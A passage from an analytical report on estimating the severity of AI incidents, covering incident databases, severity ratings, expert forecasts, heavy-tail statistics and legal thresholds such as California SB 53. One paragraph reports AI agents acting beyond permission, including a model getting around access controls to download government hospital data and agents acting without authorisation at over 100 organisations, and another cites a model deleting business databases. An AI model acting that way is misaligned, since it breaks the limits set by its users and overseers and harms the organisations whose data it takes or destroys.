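The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, to which people submit media reports. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the database's incidents are neither complete nor representative, because almost all the reports are in English and the media prefer surprising or controversial stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the steps before an incident is included. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by the database and be judged to be within scope. Databases mostly miss gradual harms because they define an incident as a single event, as *A Closer Look at the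 Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out.

Abraham and colleagues measured the effect of this filtering for self-driving cars by comparing the database with California's records, because the state requires companies that test these cars to report every collision. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, and it rose to no more than 0.20 when one series was shifted by up to six months to allow for late reporting. California also publishes the miles driven. The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat while incidents per mile appeared to fall, although that decline was not statistically significant. Most other uses of AI have no equivalent of miles driven, so nobody can tell whether more incidents mean more danger or just more use.

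Large AI incidents may be missing from the record as well as minor ones, since companies may settle large claims confidentially and governments may suppress incidents for national security reasons. Missing large incidents matter more for estimating the tail, because an analyst can fit a tail to losses above $10 million without knowing how many smaller ones there were.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger, automated collection. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models search news coverage for AI incidents and for "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events, so a trend across that date may partly reflect the change. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reports that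 the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI news events is stable.

The severity field in the OECD's incident monitor doesn't measure loss. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026) lists the severity as "AI incident", although the model had deleted entire business databases. The entry was also written within days of the event, from three news articles, but the loss from a serious failure may take months to establish.

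The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate severity. The model reads each report in the AI Incident Database and rates ten types of harm on a five-level scale. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured how well two expert reviewers agreed on these ratings for ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the experts' agreed ratings at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard.

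An early check described in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* suggested that about 20% of the automated ratings were one or two levels away from a human's. These disagreements could be very large in dollars. The second level in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* covers financial losses from $10,000 to $1 million, so even incidents with the same rating can differ a hundredfold. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which studies how concentrated harm is in this dataset of about 1,500 incidents, treats the ratings as a ranking of seriousness, not as amounts. Nobody can estimate a tail index from these ratings, because that requires amounts.

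Developers know more about their own failures, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents by mid-October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. It labelled two of the four newest cases "critical", including one in which a model got around access controls to download 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. By the start of October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*). The average severity would depend on whether an analyst counted the 19 incidents or the more than 100 affected organisations.

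### Attempts to estimate severity

No published study appears to have fitted a distribution to the dollar losses from AI incidents. The closest is *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which rates the severity of factual and other errors made by 21 language models with downloadable weights and fits several curves to each model's ratings. The best fit was a stretched exponential for 13 models, a power law with a cut-off for four and an ordinary exponential for the other four. Most models therefore made more severe errors than an exponential curve would predict. But the severity scale has only eight levels above zero, so the data can't show how the tail behaves further out. The study also rates how bad an answer is rather than how much damage it does, which depends on whether anyone acts on it.

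Another approach borrows a distribution from a similar technology. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting from the record of, for example, conventional warehouse machinery and adding a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts would set both that probability and the tail index. Suppose ordinary failures cost $1 million on average, and 1% of failures come from a generalised Pareto distribution with a scale of $10 million. The overall mean is $1.2 million if the experts set the tail index at 0.5, $2 million at 0.9 and $11 million at 0.99, and ordinary failures contribute only about $1 million of it in each case.

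Models of specific threats also rely on judgement, but they break the problem into smaller questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* asks experts separately about the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm if it does. A computer then repeatedly draws values for all four to produce a distribution of total harm. This makes it easier to see where experts disagree, but it can't correct a mistake they share about the largest possible attack.

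In other surveys, experts directly estimate the probability of passing a threshold. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards, with the highest estimate, 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered an event that should be more likely, since it requires only 50 deaths instead of 1 million, or the same $100 billion of damage. The median expert on the panel gave this event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, below the 21.5% in Saeri and colleagues' survey for one type of risk alone.

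Part of the discrepancy may come from the definitions, because Saeri and colleagues also count intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. This doesn't explain the discrepancy with Metaculus, whose forecasters in October 2025 gave a 40% chance of an AI malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. Any such event would also pass the panel's lower thresholds, so the panel's probability should be higher than Metaculus's, but it is less than half as large.

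The Metaculus forecasts also imply a very heavy tail. The probability for the lower threshold, 100 deaths or $1 billion, was 80%. If events arrive independently, that corresponds to an average of 1.6 events, and the 40% for the higher threshold corresponds to 0.5. Raising the death threshold tenfold reduces the expected number of events only about threefold. Under a power law, that means a tail index of about 2, and the change in the dollar threshold implies an even higher one. Either index would make the mean infinite. The forecasters probably didn't intend this, since few people check two such answers against each other.

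The mean from the play-money market depends almost entirely on the value assigned to its top band, which has no upper limit. Traders gave a 64% chance that the worst three-day AI event by 2027 would cause fewer than 100 deaths or less than $100 million of damage, but the site displayed an expected value of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. About 98% of that comes from the 5% chance of at least 100,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage. To get this mean, the site must have valued the top band at roughly 2.8 million deaths or $2.8 trillion, which no trader had forecast.

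### Ten large losses

Better records would not solve the problem quickly. Suppose an insurer has a complete list of AI losses above $10 million, and the ten losses on it are $11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 24, 31, 47 and 100 million. The Hill estimator, with $10 million as the threshold, gives a tail index of 0.8. Its standard error is 0.8/√10 = 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.3.

The mean, expected shortfall and expectiles are finite only if the index is below 1. The estimate is less than one standard error below 1, so the insurer can't tell whether they are finite. The ten losses average $29 million, but the true mean of losses above $10 million is $14 million if the index is 0.3, $50 million if it is 0.8, and infinite if it is 1 or more.

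With so few losses, the usual formula also gives an interval that is too optimistic. For an exact power law, the correct interval is 0.47 to 1.67, which extends further into the range where the mean is infinite. If the estimate stayed at 0.8, the insurer would need about 62 losses before the usual interval excluded 1. A single new event could change the conclusion, since an eleventh loss of $1 billion would raise the estimate to 1.15 and the average loss from $29 million to $117 million.

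### Capping the loss

Real losses can't be infinite, so their mean always exists. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses this fact to estimate the average death toll of wars from 565 conflicts over the past two thousand years, with deaths scaled to today's population. The tail index was about 1.6, with a standard error of 0.13, so the mean would be infinite if nothing limited the deaths. But a war can't kill more than the world's population, which was 7.2 billion in 2015.

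Their method stretches the data so that the limit moves to infinity. If L is the lower threshold and H the cap, a death toll y becomes

z = L − H × ln[(H − y) / (H − L)].

Far below the cap, z is almost the same as y, but it grows without limit as y approaches H. Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the z values and convert back to calculate what they call the shadow mean. For wars with at least 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean was 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. The recorded average is lower because no recorded war came near the cap. Raising the cap to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million.

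The war data are much better than anything available for AI. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above their threshold, the tail index stayed above 1 in more than 99% of 100,000 trials. It fell below 1 only when the removed conflicts were mostly extreme ones such as the world wars. But the size of the correction isn't settled. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), puts the true mean at at least three times the recorded average.

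In the same data, wars with at least 5 million deaths, not scaled for population, have started about 93 years apart on average. If they start at random, there is a 52% chance that a gap between them lasts 60 years or more. A few years without an AI catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

For AI, both the tail index and the cap are uncertain. Applying Cirillo and Taleb's formula to the insurer's losses gives these means, in millions of dollars:

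| Tail index | No cap | Cap of $100 billion | Cap of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 48 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 96 | 142 |
| 1.3 | infinite | 297 | 923 |

The cap makes every mean finite, but the highest mean is still 65 times the lowest. The cap has little effect on the mean when the index is below 1 and a large effect when it is 1.3. World population is a natural limit on deaths, but there is no agreed limit on financial losses. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage that could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it caused an economic slowdown. An analyst's choice of column could depend on whether they count the slowdown.

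### Probabilities at a legal threshold

Exceedance probabilities don't require a finite mean, and legislators have already set some thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A $2 billion loss caused by an ordinary software error would not count, and neither would ten separate $500 million incidents, even if they had the same cause.

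Such thresholds can change. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the limit as more than 100 people. If deaths follow a power law with a tail index of 0.8, lowering the limit from 100 to 50 makes qualifying events 2.4 times as frequent. With an index of 0.5, it makes them four times as frequent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its own threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. With an index of 0.8, only one in 750 losses above $1 billion would also be above $200 billion, so "severe harm" in OpenAI's sense could be unlikely even when a catastrophe in California's sense is likely.

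SB 53 will produce little data on the severity of AI incidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but they only have to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't have to state the size of the loss. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

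An exceedance probability is at present the most defensible summary of incident severity. It exists whatever the tail index is, and the outcome is usually clear enough to score. It can be imprecise, though, because it depends heavily on the tail index. In the insurer's example, the chance that a loss above $10 million also exceeds $1 billion is one in 4.6 million with an index of 0.3 and one in 35 with an index of 1.3. The probability would therefore have to come mainly from expert judgement, and a report should say so. Panels should state the deadline, give separate probabilities for deaths and dollars, and use several thresholds to show how quickly the probability falls.

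A mean, expected shortfall or expectile is defensible only with a stated cap and a range of tail indices. The exception is an average that counts each loss only up to a fairly low limit. If the insurer's policies pay at most $100 million per loss, the average payment is $14 million with an index of 0.3 and $40 million with an index of 1.3. That range is narrow enough to help set a price, because the average doesn't depend on losses larger than any the insurer has seen. The average leaves out the part of each loss above $100 million, which someone else would have to bear.

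Quantiles are a reasonable choice for totals that an official body publishes every year. One example is the FBI's figure for cybercrime losses, though it covers all cybercrime, not just attacks that use AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's next annual figure will be a first check on these forecasts.
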